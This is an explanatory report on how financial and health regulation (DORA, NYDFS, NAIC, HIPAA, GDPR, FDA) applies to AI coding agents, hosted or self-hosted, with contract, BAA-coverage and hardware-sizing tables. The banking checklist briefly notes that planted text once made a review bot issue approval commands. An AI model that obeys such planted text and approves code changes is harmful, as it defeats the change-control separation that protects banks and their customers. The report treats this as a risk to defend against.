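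In June 2023, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued broader guidance on third-party relationships. It applies to any business arrangement between a bank and another entity, so it covers a review-bot vendor that never sees customer data. It describes what a bank should do at each stage, from planning and checking the supplier to ending the contract, and calls for more care with critical activities. The agencies stated that the guidance does not have the force of law, but examiners use it when they assess a bank, and a bank that ignored it would have to explain why its own approach was sound.

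New York's cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, comes closest to covering source code itself. It binds firms licensed by New York's Department of Financial Services, including state-chartered banks and insurers, but not national banks. Its definition of "nonpublic information" includes business information whose disclosure would cause a material adverse impact on the firm's business, operations or security. Payments code with unfixed flaws could well meet that definition, but code for a bank's careers page would not. The regulation requires firms to encrypt such information on external networks and in storage, but not during processing, so a firm can use a hosted model and still comply.

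Part 500 requires written policies on suppliers, due diligence, contract terms and periodic assessments, according to Inside Privacy's *NYDFS publishes industry guidance on managing cyber risks*. On 21 October 2025, the New York Department of Financial Services issued a letter about suppliers with access to firms' systems or nonpublic information. The letter added no rules, but National Law Review's *New York Department of Financial Services’ Industry Letter* (2025) suggests that it may signal closer regulatory attention, and Nelson Mullins' *NYDFS Issues Additional Guidance on Managing Risks Related to Third-Party Service Providers* advises firms to expect it. A review bot has access to a firm's systems through its repository token, so a bank would be wise to include it in these assessments even though code is not customer data.

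### The UK and Singapore

In the UK, which did not adopt DORA, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises banks and insurers and covered outsourcing and third-party risk in a 2021 supervisory statement. The PRA counts a firm's own sensitive information as data and expects audit rights and exit plans for material arrangements. It takes a risk-based view of where firms keep data and does not require them to keep it in the UK. A separate regime, in force since January 2025, lets UK regulators oversee suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical.

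Singapore's banking law protects customer information. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's 2021 guidelines on technology risk also cover secure coding and source code review. Under these, a bank should assess the risks to the confidentiality and integrity of its systems and data at a supplier before it signs a contract. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the authority considers how well a bank follows them when it assesses the bank's risk.

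### How the rules for insurers differ

EU insurers have the same duties under DORA as banks, including the register, the contract terms and the exit plans. Germany's insurance association, GDV, has published model contract clauses for DORA but warns that supervisors have not approved them.

In an August 2025 opinion on AI governance, EIOPA also asked insurers to manage AI systems in proportion to their risk, through measures such as record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity, and held them responsible for systems they buy from others. The opinion is mainly about AI that affects policyholders, for example in pricing or claims. A bot that comments on code has little to do with those uses, so most of the relevant requirements would come from DORA.

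The difference is larger in the US, where the states regulate insurance. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), made up of state regulators, drafts model laws, but each binds insurers only in states that adopt it. More than 20 states have adopted versions of its 2017 Insurance Data Security Model Law.

The model law borrows heavily from New York's rules. Its definition of nonpublic information also includes business information whose disclosure would materially harm the insurer, so it can cover source code. Insurers must use secure development practices for their own software, exercise due diligence in choosing suppliers and require them to protect the information they hold. In one respect, an insurer's code may have clearer protection than a national bank's, because the Gramm-Leach-Bliley standards cover only customer information. An insurer operating nationwide still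 has to check which states changed the definition.

The NAIC's model bulletin on AI, issued in December 2023 and adopted by about half the states, is less relevant to coding tools. Under it, insurers should have a written programme governing AI systems that make or support decisions about insurance, and contracts that give them audit rights over AI suppliers and require those suppliers to cooperate with regulators. A bot that reviews a claims system's code does not decide claims. But if an insurer lets an agent write the rules that approve or reject claims, and the resulting system uses AI, the bulletin applies to that system and a regulator could ask how the insurer tested it.

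New York has enforced its rules against insurers as well as banks. Its October 2025 letter on suppliers followed a series of cybersecurity settlements with health and auto insurers and drew on recent examinations and investigations, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Raises Standards for Third-Party Cybersecurity Vendors* (2025). US health insurers must also comply with HIPAA, which adds requirements for any supplier that handles patients' data.

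### A review bot on the payments code

Suppose a German bank wants a hosted review bot to comment on every change to its payments code. The vendor runs the bot on rented cloud servers and sends the code to a model developer. The bank's third-party risk team would have to answer these questions:

1. *Does the bot support a critical function?* Payments are critical. If the bot only posts comments, engineers can review changes without it, and the bank can reasonably argue that losing the bot would not disrupt payments. The argument fails if the bank blocks every release until the bot has finished, and it is weak if the bot can change the code.
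2. *What can the bot reach?* The team should limit its access to the payments repository, then check that repository for passwords, real customer records and modules that a supplier has licensed to the bank.
3. *Who receives the code, and in which countries?* The answer has to cover the vendor, the model developer and each company's cloud provider.
4. *What does each of them keep, and for how long?* DORA sets no maximum, but Article 11 of the Commission's regulation requires a process for securely deleting data stored externally that the bank no longer needs.
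5. *Can the bot approve changes?* Under Article 17 of the same regulation, whoever approves a change must be independent of whoever requested and made it. A bot that writes a fix and then approves it would break this separation, and planted text has already made one review bot issue approval commands.
6. *Would the bank notice misuse?* It needs records of what the bot read and changed, kept where an intruder at the vendor cannot alter them.
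7. *How would the bank stop?* It should be able to revoke the bot's access within minutes and carry on with human reviewers.

The first answer determines how much of the contract the bank has to negotiate. The table lists the main terms in Article 30, based on the text in Springlex's *Article 30 Key contractual provisions* (2022). The last column is an estimate for a vendor's ordinary business terms before negotiation.

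| Contract term | Article | When the bank needs it | Do ordinary terms meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full description of the service | 30(2)(a) | Always | Usually |
| Countries of processing and storage, with notice of changes | 30(2)(b) | Always | Partly; storage is more common than processing |
| Confidentiality and security of data | 30(2)(c) | Always | Usually |
| Return of data if the vendor fails or the contract ends | 30(2)(d) | Always | Partly |
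| Help with incidents, free or at a price set in advance | 30(2)(f) | Always | Rarely |
| Full cooperation with the bank's supervisors | 30(2)(g) | Always | Rarely |
| Termination rights that satisfy supervisors | 30(2)(h) | Always | Partly |
| Part in the bank's simulated attacks | 30(3)(d) | Critical functions | Rarely |
| Unrestricted access, inspection and audit | 30(3)(e) | Critical functions | Rarely; vendors tend to offer an outside auditor's report |
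| Continued service during a transition period | 30(3)(f) | Critical functions | Rarely |

The ordinary terms would probably leave gaps even for a bot that supports no critical function. A vendor could fill most of them with an addendum. The large cloud providers offer these for DORA, but a start-up that sells a review bot may be unfamiliar with them.

The vendor may also want payment for agreeing to the required terms. In EIOPA's *3370* (2025), a company reported that a critical supplier had refused to sign a DORA addendum unless the company bought a "regulatory package". The supplier wanted payment for its part in handling incidents. Article 30(2)(f) allows a charge for that if the parties set it in advance, but that does not mean a supplier can charge for all the other required terms. EIOPA rejected the question, so the company did not get an answer. According to DORA's recital 28, financial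 firms often struggle to negotiate terms that suit the rules they must follow, partly because suppliers sell standardised services.

Article 30 does not include a no-training promise, so the bank has to obtain one as part of the confidentiality terms. A contract could include every item in the table and still not rule out training on the bank's code. A vendor that offers no training and zero data retention could still fail a DORA review if it won't cooperate with the bank's supervisor.

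Shared hosting complicates the audit right because an inspector looking at one bank's data could see another's. Article 30(3)(e) lets the parties agree on other forms of assurance where an inspection would affect other customers' rights. Under such an agreement, a bank could rely on an auditor's report for routine checks as long as it kept the right to inspect. A bank that wanted the bot quickly would limit it to comments, without write access, record why it considered the bot non-critical, and negotiate the shorter list. If the vendor's software could not work without write access, the team would have good reason to treat it as critical or look for another product.

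### Does the law forbid external hosting?

Tabnine sells a self-hosted coding agent and markets it by arguing that regulated firms have no alternative. In *The Coding Agent That Runs in Your Environment. Fully*, Yahav writes that organisations under rules such as HIPAA and SOX, or under internal data policies, "cannot send source code and prompts to external endpoints", and that this constraint cannot be negotiated or waived.

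Financial law does not bar banks from using hosted models. DORA has a chapter on outside suppliers, which implies that banks may use them, and the US, UK and Singaporean rules likewise cover how firms should manage suppliers. SOX, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, concerns the accuracy of companies' financial reports and the controls behind them, and does not ban hosting code elsewhere. According to Help Net Security, every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important took part in designing Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which also suggests that the law allows them to use hosted models.

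Yahav's argument about ITAR, the US export rules for defence technology, is stronger, because sending controlled technical data to foreign staff or servers can count as an export that needs a licence. Few banks hold such data, though. Yahav later weakens the article's claim by conceding that dependence on a vendor is acceptable for "some organizations", though not for regulated ones.

Yahav's account of sales meetings that end as soon as someone mentions an external API is believable, but it is evidence only of what security chiefs decide, and they might have several reasons for that decision.

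| Where the limit comes from | Example | How a bank could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Contract terms under DORA Article 30 | It cannot; it must get the terms or choose another vendor |
| Examiners' expectations | The 2023 US guidance; New York's supplier letter | By showing that another approach controls the risk |
| Contracts with others | A licence that bars sharing a supplier's module | By renegotiating the licence |
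| The bank's own policy | A rule that payments code never leaves its network | By a decision of its own management |

A bank may reasonably decide that its fraud-scoring code is too valuable to send to a vendor, whatever the contract promises. But calling that choice a legal requirement hides the trade-off from the people who should weigh it. It can also lead the bank to apply the same ban to low-risk code, such as the code for its careers page.

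DORA still applies to a bank that self-hosts. Recital 63 lists software providers among the suppliers the law covers, so a bank that runs Tabnine on its own machines and receives regular updates should expect to put the contract in its register and assess the supplier. Self-hosting makes it much easier to establish who receives the code and what they keep, but it does not change the questions about write access and approval.

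Yahav's claim comes close to being true in one situation, when a vendor refuses the terms that Article 30 requires. An EU bank then cannot lawfully use the service, however good its security. A large bank can usually get an addendum with those terms. A small insurer with 20 engineers may have no bargaining power, and if none of the hosted vendors it can afford will sign, it may have to self-host or do without the tools.

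## What must health organisations control, and how do the three sectors differ?

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, protects information about patients rather than source code itself. A hospital could send an entire repository to an AI vendor without HIPAA applying, provided the repository held nothing about a real patient. Yahav's claim that HIPAA stops organisations from sending code to outside endpoints is wrong as a general statement of the law. But hospitals often have patient data in places where developers don't expect it, and a coding agent may send it to the vendor before anyone notices.

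### How patient data gets into code and prompts

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) defines protected health information (PHI) as information about a person's health, care or payment for care that identifies the person or could reasonably do so. A name in a phone book is not PHI, but it becomes PHI when it appears next to a note that the person attended a certain clinic. PHI excludes the employment records that a hospital holds as an employer, so a bug in its payroll system may raise other privacy questions but would not involve PHI.

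Real patient records get into a hospital's code in ordinary ways. A developer copies a record that broke the software into a test file to check that the fault doesn't return, and the version history keeps the record even after someone deletes the file. A failing program writes the whole message it was handling to a log. An analyst exports part of a database to test a query and leaves the extract in the project folder. A nurse attaches a screenshot of a patient's chart to a fault report.

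An agent that runs the failing test, reads the log and opens the bug report could send all the patient data in them to a hosted AI tool in a few minutes. A scan of the repository for patients' names would not normally read the text in screenshots. A log line with no name in it may still contain a web address that includes a medical record number and the type of medical test.

### Who needs an agreement, and when

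HIPAA applies to "covered entities", which are health plans (including US health insurers), clearinghouses that process health transactions, and providers that carry out certain standard transactions electronically. It also applies to their business associates. The regulation, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*, defines a business associate as an outside party that "creates, receives, maintains, or transmits" protected health information (PHI) on a covered entity's behalf. A covered entity needs a business associate agreement (BAA) with that party before giving it any PHI.

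An AI vendor receives PHI when a prompt contains a patient's record. Zero data retention (ZDR) shortens the time the vendor holds the record, but the hospital still needs a BAA. The same requirement applies to the hospital's suppliers. If a software company maintains a hospital's appointment system and its engineers use a hosted agent on real appointment data, the company is the hospital's business associate and needs its own BAA with the AI vendor, which the hospital may never have heard of.

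HHS treats cloud providers that store PHI as business associates. It rejected their argument that they are mere "conduits" like internet service providers, because they store PHI and so have ongoing access to it, according to the National Law Review. HHS also includes providers that hold only encrypted PHI without the key, despite the argument that they cannot see it, because they still receive and maintain it for the covered entity. Customer-managed keys therefore don't remove the need for a BAA. A hospital that stores its agent sessions in its own cloud account, as Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards allow, needs a BAA with the cloud provider if the sessions contain PHI.

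HIPAA does not require anyone to report the theft of PHI that the provider had encrypted to HHS's standard, as long as the thief does not get the key. This exception does not help with prompts that a thief captures during inference.

### Sending less, or nothing that identifies a patient

Even with a BAA, a covered entity such as a hospital must take reasonable steps to limit the PHI it discloses to what the task needs, under the standard in HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement*. The standard's exemption for disclosures to a provider for treatment does not cover fixing software. For routine disclosures, the hospital can write a standard protocol instead of reviewing each one. If a task needs whole medical records, the hospital's policy must say so and explain why.

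Coding agents fit this standard badly because it assumes that a person decides what to disclose. An agent chooses which files to open, and *ContextBench* found that most of the lines agents open are irrelevant to the fix. A hospital would have trouble arguing that a log with 600 patients' results was the minimum necessary to repair one date field. The most practical control is to keep real records out of any folder the agent can reach.

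HIPAA stops applying to data once the hospital has de-identified it, and HHS accepts two methods. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, medical record numbers, device serial numbers, IP addresses and every date relating to the patient except the year. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone. Under Expert Determination, a person with suitable statistical training concludes that the risk of identification is very small and documents the reasons.

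Some common developer habits fail the Safe Harbor test. Replacing a medical record number with a hash, a scrambled code computed from the number, fails because a replacement code must not derive from information about the patient. Deleting the name column also fails if the notes identify the patient. In an HHS example, a hospital must remove a note's description of the patient as executive vice president of the state university. It may keep a stray "Newark, NJ" with no clear meaning.

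For debugging, an invented record that reproduces the fault is usually better than a real one with identifying details removed. If an import program fails on patients born on 29 February, removing the birth date to satisfy Safe Harbor also removes the value that triggers the failure.

### Breach notification and the delayed Security Rule

Under HHS's *Breach Notification Rule*, any disclosure of PHI that HIPAA does not permit counts as a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that the data was compromised. The organisation must notify the affected patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. It must also notify HHS within 60 days if the breach affects 500 or more people, but it can report smaller breaches once a year. If a breach affects more than 500 residents of one state, the organisation must also tell the news media.

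A business associate that suffers a breach has to notify the hospital within the same 60 days and, where possible, identify the patients affected. Identifying them could be difficult for an AI vendor with thousands of unstructured prompts. The hospital could do so only if it had kept its own record of what its agents sent.

On 6 January 2025, HHS proposed stricter technical standards in an update to the HIPAA Security Rule, which governs electronic PHI. The proposal would require organisations to map how electronic PHI moves through their systems and to get written confirmation of safeguards from business associates every year. A hospital using hosted agents would presumably have to include them in that map.

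The HIPAA Security Rule update has not taken effect. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the government's regulatory agenda moved the projected date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027 and classed the rule as a "long-term action". Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) describes the new date as a sign that HHS has not abandoned the rule, and Alston & Bird's *HHS Office for Civil Rights Delays Final HIPAA Security Rule Until 2027* (2026) says it may still go forward in some form. But Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* notes that July 2027 is an estimate, not a statutory deadline. Hospitals remain under the existing rule, which already requires them to assess the risks to electronic PHI.

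### What the vendors' agreements cover

A BAA with an AI vendor does not cover everything the vendor sells. The table shows BAA coverage as of November 2026 for the tools a hospital developer is most likely to use, based on Anthropic's published list and OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality*.

| Tool and connection | Does the vendor's BAA cover it? |
|---|---|
| Claude Code in the terminal, with the hospital's Enterprise account | Yes, with Anthropic's HIPAA configuration or ZDR |
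| Claude Code with an API key | Only with ZDR |
| Claude Code as an extension in VS Code or JetBrains editors | No |
| Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry | No; the hospital has to ask the cloud provider about coverage |
| Anthropic's review bot and cloud sessions | No; the HIPAA configuration turns them off |
| Codex in the terminal, editor or desktop app, with an eligible ChatGPT account | Yes, for the data OpenAI processes |
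| Codex in the cloud, from an eligible ChatGPT workspace | Yes |
| Codex with an API key | Yes, if the BAA includes the API with Modified Retention |

Anthropic's BAA covers use of Claude in the terminal but not in editor extensions, even with the same subscription and model. The extensions also get the HIPAA configuration, but Anthropic leaves it to the hospital to tell staff to keep PHI out of them. Staff may therefore have access to working features that the hospital may not use with patient data.

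Accepting Anthropic's BAA does not by itself extend it to Claude Code, according to *HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans*. The hospital account's Primary Owner also has to apply a configuration that is available only to customers with an Anthropic account team and that the owner cannot later remove. Older agreements may cover less, because Anthropic's current list of covered features applies to BAAs accepted after 2 December 2025 for Enterprise plans and after 1 April 2026 for several API features. OpenAI lets established API customers accept a standard BAA online, but warns that doing so does not make their software compliant. It also tells them to keep PHI out of support requests and screenshots.

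Whether a BAA covers web search depends on the vendor and the type of search. OpenAI's BAA excludes live web search through its API, presumably because the model may put patient details into a query that leaves OpenAI's systems. The BAA can cover searches of stored pages, but only for a project with ZDR. Anthropic's BAA covers web search in Claude Code, but the HIPAA configuration turns off fetching a page by its URL. Neither vendor's BAA covers what an outside service does with the data it receives, so if an agent reads bug tracker tickets that contain PHI, the organisation needs a separate agreement for the tracker.

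Anthropic's BAA also covers a mode in which Claude Code runs commands without asking for approval, but Anthropic notes that "covered" means only that the BAA applies. A hospital could use that mode on patient data without breaching its BAA and still fail its own duty to manage risk.

OpenAI's BAA of November 2024 covered the API only with zero retention, and an earlier version of Anthropic's policy offered a BAA only to API customers who qualified for zero retention. Both vendors no longer tie BAAs to zero retention. OpenAI now covers its interfaces for stored files and batches of requests "even if data is retained". HIPAA allows this, because a business associate may store PHI as long as it protects it and uses it only as the BAA permits. A hospital with a BAA can therefore comply with the law without zero retention, but it still needs a BAA to send PHI even if the vendor retains nothing.

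Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* explains that Claude Code users can send protected health information (PHI) to models that require 30-day retention, such as Fable 5, if the hospital has applied the HIPAA configuration. A hospital that relies on zero data retention (ZDR) for its coverage generally cannot use those models. Anthropic also does not allow ZDR and its HIPAA-ready settings in the same API organisation, so a hospital that needs both must run two organisations and track which one each team uses.

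Under the BAA, the hospital may have to pay most of the cost of a mistake. In OpenAI's November 2024 text, both parties agree that whatever PHI the customer sends is the minimum necessary, so the customer has to make that judgement. OpenAI promises to report incidents "promptly" but sets no deadline in hours. It caps its liability under the healthcare addendum at $1 million or three times the customer's annual payments, whichever is greater. Notifying patients, answering regulators and defending lawsuits after a large breach could cost a hospital much more.

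### A failing laboratory result at a hospital

Suppose a hospital's nightly import of laboratory results rejects one message because the result is "<0.01" and the program expects a plain number. The message also contains the patient's name, birth date and medical record number. A developer pastes the whole message into a coding agent and asks for a fix.

If a BAA covers the developer's tool, such as Claude Code in the terminal with the HIPAA configuration, the disclosure is generally lawful, because the hospital may use PHI to run its own operations and may use a business associate to help. The developer has still sent more than necessary, because the bug is in the result field and the characters "<0.01" alone would have explained it. The transcript that Claude Code saves on the laptop now also holds the patient's record, and if the laptop is unencrypted, a thief who took it would have that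 record.

If the developer had used the editor extension, the BAA would not have applied, and the hospital would have been in much the same legal position as one with no BAA.

Without a BAA, the disclosure breaks HIPAA, and the hospital must presume a breach. It must notify the patient unless one of the rule's exceptions applies or it can show, using at least the four factors HHS lists, a low probability that the data was compromised.

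| Factor | A personal chatbot account that allows training | A business API account with ZDR |
|---|---|---|
| What the data reveals | Name, birth date and a test result | The same |
| Who received it | A company with no HIPAA agreement, under consumer terms | The same company, under a contract with confidentiality terms |
| Whether anyone acquired or viewed it | The vendor stored it | The vendor processed it without keeping the prompt |
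| How far the hospital has reduced the risk | It can delete the chat, but may not be able to undo training | It can ask for written confirmation |

The hospital with the personal account would probably have to notify the patient. With ZDR, the hospital could argue that the probability of compromise was low. It might also rely on an exception that applies if it believed in good faith that the recipient could not have retained the data. That argument would be weaker if the vendor had flagged the session and kept it. HHS places the burden of proof on the hospital, which would need to document its reasoning either way.

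Avoiding notification would not excuse the missing business associate agreement (BAA). JD Supra's *OCR Issues Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing* describes an earlier settlement between HHS's Office for Civil Rights and a covered entity that had no BAA with a cloud provider storing data on more than 3,000 people. Signing a BAA afterwards would not make the original disclosure compliant.

The hospital's notification duties also depend on how many patients' records were sent. For one pasted message, the hospital writes to one patient and lists the incident in its annual report to HHS. If the agent had also searched the log and sent 600 patients' results, the hospital might have had to notify all of them and HHS within 60 days, and possibly the press.

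If the hospital runs the model on its own machines, the paste does not disclose anything to an outsider. HHS says that supplying software does not make a vendor a business associate if the vendor has no access to PHI, so the hospital would not need a BAA with the vendor. The minimum-necessary standard still applies to internal use. The server's logs may now contain patient data, and the hospital has to restrict who can read them.

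Vendor support is the weak point, because HHS says that a vendor that sees patient information while troubleshooting is a business associate. If a developer sends the vendor a crash report containing the laboratory message, the hospital must already have a BAA with the vendor. It also needs one with the cloud provider if it runs the model on rented machines. Arrangements are simpler for a contract engineer who works mainly on the hospital's premises, because the hospital may treat that person as part of its workforce.

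### Europe and the UK

The EU's GDPR applies more widely than HIPAA. It covers personal data held by almost any organisation, including a fitness app or an employer's sick-leave system, and treats health data as a "special category" that organisations may process only on listed grounds, such as providing care. A hospital needs a data-processing contract with an AI vendor and a legal basis for any transfer outside the European Economic Area (EEA). If the hospital replaces names with codes that it can reverse, the GDPR still applies to its data.

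If a German developer pasted the laboratory message into a personal account, the hospital would have to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach was unlikely to put the patient at risk. This deadline is shorter than the one for notifying HHS. The hospital would have to tell the patient only if the risk was high.

Some countries add rules on hosting. France requires companies that host health data on behalf of care providers to hold a certification called HDS, and the current version of its standard requires them to store the data in the EEA. A French hospital that keeps its patient records with a certified host could still have a problem if an agent sends a record to an uncertified AI vendor that keeps prompts for 30 days. Whether a vendor that stores nothing counts as a host is less clear, so the hospital should get legal advice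 before relying on zero data retention (ZDR). Germany requires cloud services that process health data for its statutory health system to have a security attestation called C5.

The UK kept the GDPR's rules on health data after leaving the EU. Organisations with access to NHS patient data must also complete the Data Security and Protection Toolkit, a yearly self-assessment. When the NHS buys digital products for patients and staff, it applies separate criteria, which include clinical safety and data protection. A coding agent is not a clinical product, but the supplier of a clinical product such as a prescribing system must assess its clinical risks whether or not an agent helped write the code.

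### Makers of medical devices

A company that makes insulin pumps has reason to control its source code even when the code contains no patient data, because regulators set requirements for how it develops software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires makers of internet-capable devices to list their software components and have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Its quality rules, which have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026, require device makers to validate the software they use in their quality systems in proportion to the risk. EU law also requires makers to follow a controlled process when developing device software.

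None of these rules bans hosted AI tools, and the FDA does not normally collect a device's source code. The rules focus on integrity, meaning that the maker must know what changed, why, and how it tested the change. Apart from any benefit to secrecy, self-hosting makes a validation easier to keep current, because a vendor can update or withdraw a hosted model at any time, while a self-hosted model stays the same until the maker replaces it. The advantage is modest, however, because a maker that thoroughly reviews and tests every change gets most of its assurance from the tests rather than from the tool that wrote the code.

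Confidentiality still matters to device makers because a flaw in an implanted or bedside device may take months to repair, which makes stolen code more dangerous. Device logs can also contain patients' readings. A maker that stores those readings in the cloud for hospitals is a business associate, so its engineers need the same BAA as a hospital's engineers before they give the logs to a hosted agent.

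### Banking, insurance and health compared

Financial and health law differ most in what triggers them. DORA applies when a firm depends on a technology service, so it can still cover a tool that a bank runs on its own machines. HIPAA covers an AI vendor that has access to patient data, so a hospital can take the vendor out of scope by keeping that data in-house. Self-hosting therefore saves a hospital more legal work than it saves a bank. A hospital can also get much of the same benefit from a hosted tool by giving it only invented records, but this does not help a bank whose main concern is the code itself.

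| | Banking | Insurance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rules protect | EU: data and systems, including code. US: mainly customer information; New York adds sensitive business information | EU: as for banks. US: customer information and, under the NAIC model law, sensitive business information | Patient data; for medical devices, also the integrity of the code |
| Who supervises | EU: national supervisors and the European Central Bank. US: federal and state banking agencies | EU: national supervisors. US: state insurance regulators, plus HHS for health plans | US: HHS, and the FDA for devices. Europe: data-protection and health authorities |
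| Required contract | EU: DORA's Article 30 terms. US: security terms for suppliers that see customer information | EU: as for banks. US: supplier safeguards; a BAA where a health plan shares PHI | US: a BAA. Europe: a data-processing contract |
| Location rules | DORA: the contract must name the countries | As for banks | HIPAA: none. GDPR: limits on transfers. France: certified hosts and storage in the EEA |
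| Incident reporting | DORA: first notice of a major incident within 4 hours of classifying it and 24 hours of learning of it. US federal rule: 36 hours | EU: as for banks. NAIC model law: 72 hours. Health plans: HIPAA as well | HIPAA: up to 60 days. GDPR: 72 hours to the authority |
| Exit plans | DORA: tested plans for critical functions. US guidance: plans in proportion to risk | EU: as for banks | BAA: return or destroy PHI where feasible. HIPAA also requires contingency plans for systems that hold it |
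| What self-hosting changes | Fewer companies receive the code, but supplier rules can still apply to the software | As for banks; health plans also gain the benefits listed for health | No BAA with the tool vendor if it never sees PHI; a cloud provider that holds PHI still needs one |

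## How does a self-hosted coding tool work, and what still leaves the network?

Self-hosting can remove a hospital's need for the agreement with its AI vendor and reduce the number of companies that receive a bank's code, but only if the software and the model both run on machines the customer controls. Several products sold as "self-hosted" in 2026 met only part of that condition. To check a product, a buyer needs to know what its parts are and where each one runs.

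### The parts and how they connect

Suppose the bank runs everything itself, and its engineer asks the agent to fix the failing payments test. The agent's software builds the prompt on the laptop, as it would for a hosted model, but sends it to an address inside the bank. A gateway there checks the engineer's identity, records the request and passes it to a model server, a program that holds the model in the memory of graphics processors and generates the answer. When the answer is a command, the agent runs it in a sandbox and sends the result to the model through the gateway.

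| Part | What it does | Private data it may hold |
|---|---|---|
| Editor plug-in or agent | Builds prompts and shows answers | Open files, session transcripts |
| Gateway | Checks users, logs requests, chooses the model | Logged prompts and answers |
| Repository index | Finds code related to a question | Text or embeddings of every indexed repository |
| Model server | Runs the model | Prompts, while conversations are active |
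| Open-weight model | Supplies the trained parameters | None, unless the bank trained it on its own code |
| Sandbox | Runs the agent's commands in isolation | A copy of the repository, test data, credentials |
| Update channel | Brings in new software and models | None, but it can bring in malicious code |

GitLab, whose platform many companies use to store and review code, sells an arrangement like this. According to GitLab's *Self-hosted models*, a customer that runs its own gateway can keep all requests and answers in its own environment. A request goes from the user to the customer's GitLab server, then to the gateway and the model, and the answer returns the same way. The GitLab server issues access tokens and the gateway verifies them, so GitLab's cloud does not need to approve each login.

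Some tools don't need the index, because an agent can search the files directly. The update channel is harder to remove, because on an air-gapped network staff have to check new versions and then carry them in. Tabnine's engineers have no access to a customer's servers, but according to Tabnine's *Private Installation* (June 2026), they work with the customer's team to set up the software and update it frequently. Models need checking too, because some older file formats can run code when a program loads them. A bank should accept only formats that contain nothing but numbers.

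### How much hardware a team needs

Two things take up most of a model server's memory. One is the model's weights, its trained parameters:

*weights in bytes* = *parameters* × *bits per parameter* ÷ 8

Mistral, a French AI company, published the weights of Mistral Large 4 in October 2026. The model has about one trillion parameters, so it needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory at eight bits per parameter, or 500 at four. It uses only 49 billion parameters for any one token (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*), but the rest must also be in memory because the next token may need them. Franzen expected the model to have a custom Mistral licence, so a bank's lawyers should read it before engineers rely on the model.

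The other large item is the key-value cache. As a model reads each token, it computes numbers that it will consult when it processes later tokens. Keeping them saves the server from rereading the whole conversation for every new word. The cache takes

*cache in bytes* = *T* × *L* × *k* × *b*

where *T* is the number of tokens in all active conversations, *L* the number of layers in the model, *k* how many numbers each layer keeps per token, and *b* the bytes per number. With ordinary attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones, *k* is 2 × heads × head size, because each head stores one key and one value. Some newer models store a compressed version instead.

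The cache estimate for Large 4 assumes the same layout as its predecessor, Mistral Large 3. ApX, a model specification site, lists 61 layers and a compressed size of 512 for that model. Designs of this kind usually keep another 64 numbers for the token's position, so *k* is 576. At two bytes per number, one token takes 61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes, or about 70 kilobytes. Without compression, the 128 heads of size 128 would need about 4 megabytes per token, 57 times as much.

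Suppose 40 of the bank's engineers use agents at the same time, each with a 125,000-token conversation, the average length of a GitHub Copilot call in June 2026. *T* is then 5 million, and the cache takes about 351 gigabytes.

NVIDIA's H200, a graphics processor common in such servers, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Mistral's published start-up command for its smaller model, Mistral Small 4, lets the server use 80% of each processor's memory, which would be about 113 gigabytes on an H200.

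| | Eight bits per parameter | Four bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |
| Cache for 40 conversations | 351 GB | 351 GB |
| Total | 1,351 GB | 851 GB |
| H200 processors needed | 12 | 8 |
| Servers, at eight processors each | 2 | 1 |

Published advice for Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, roughly matches the formula. The eight-bit version runs on eight H200s with conversations of up to 256,000 tokens, according to *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a widely used open-source model server. By the formula, those processors have room for about 12 conversations of that length, or 25 of average length.

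According to the same guide, the four-bit version of Large 3 works best for conversations under 64,000 tokens, which is about half the length of an average Copilot call. If Large 4 behaves similarly, the single-server setup in the table would suit short questions better than long agent sessions. The bank would have to test both versions on its own tasks before buying hardware.

The estimate also depends on how people work. If all 40 conversations grew to 262,144 tokens, the cache would double to about 737 gigabytes, which would still fit on two servers at eight bits, though only just. Forty active conversations might serve a few hundred engineers who use the agent now and then, but agents running unattended overnight would reach that limit faster. When the server runs short of memory, it can drop an idle conversation's cache and rebuild it later, but the engineer must then wait while it reprocesses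 the whole conversation.

Smaller models need far less memory. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) lists GLM 5.3 Flash at 320 billion parameters and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 763 billion. At eight bits per parameter, the weights alone would fill three H200s for GLM and seven for DeepSeek. The two models use similar numbers of parameters per token, 18 billion and 16 billion, so the larger one is not necessarily slower. Mistral's command for running Small 4, which has 119 billion parameters, splits the model across two processors and accepts up to 128 requests at once. These figures don't show whether a smaller model is good enough or what the hardware costs.

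### Products sold as self-hosted

Coder (2026), which sells coding agents that run entirely on the customer's infrastructure, argued in May that some organisations cannot accept a product that is only partly self-hosted. The distinction is real, though Coder benefits from it. In 2026, vendors sold four arrangements under similar names.

| Arrangement | Example and date | Agent loop | Commands | Model |
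|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the customer's machines | Tabnine private installation, June 2026 | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Self-managed application, hosted model | Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents, November 2026 | Customer | Customer | Anthropic or a cloud provider |
| Hosted model through the customer's cloud account | Claude Code in a terminal with Amazon Bedrock, late 2026 | Engineer's laptop | Engineer's laptop | Cloud provider |
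| Hosted agent, customer's sandbox | Cursor Self-Hosted Machines, August 2026 | Vendor | Customer | Vendor |

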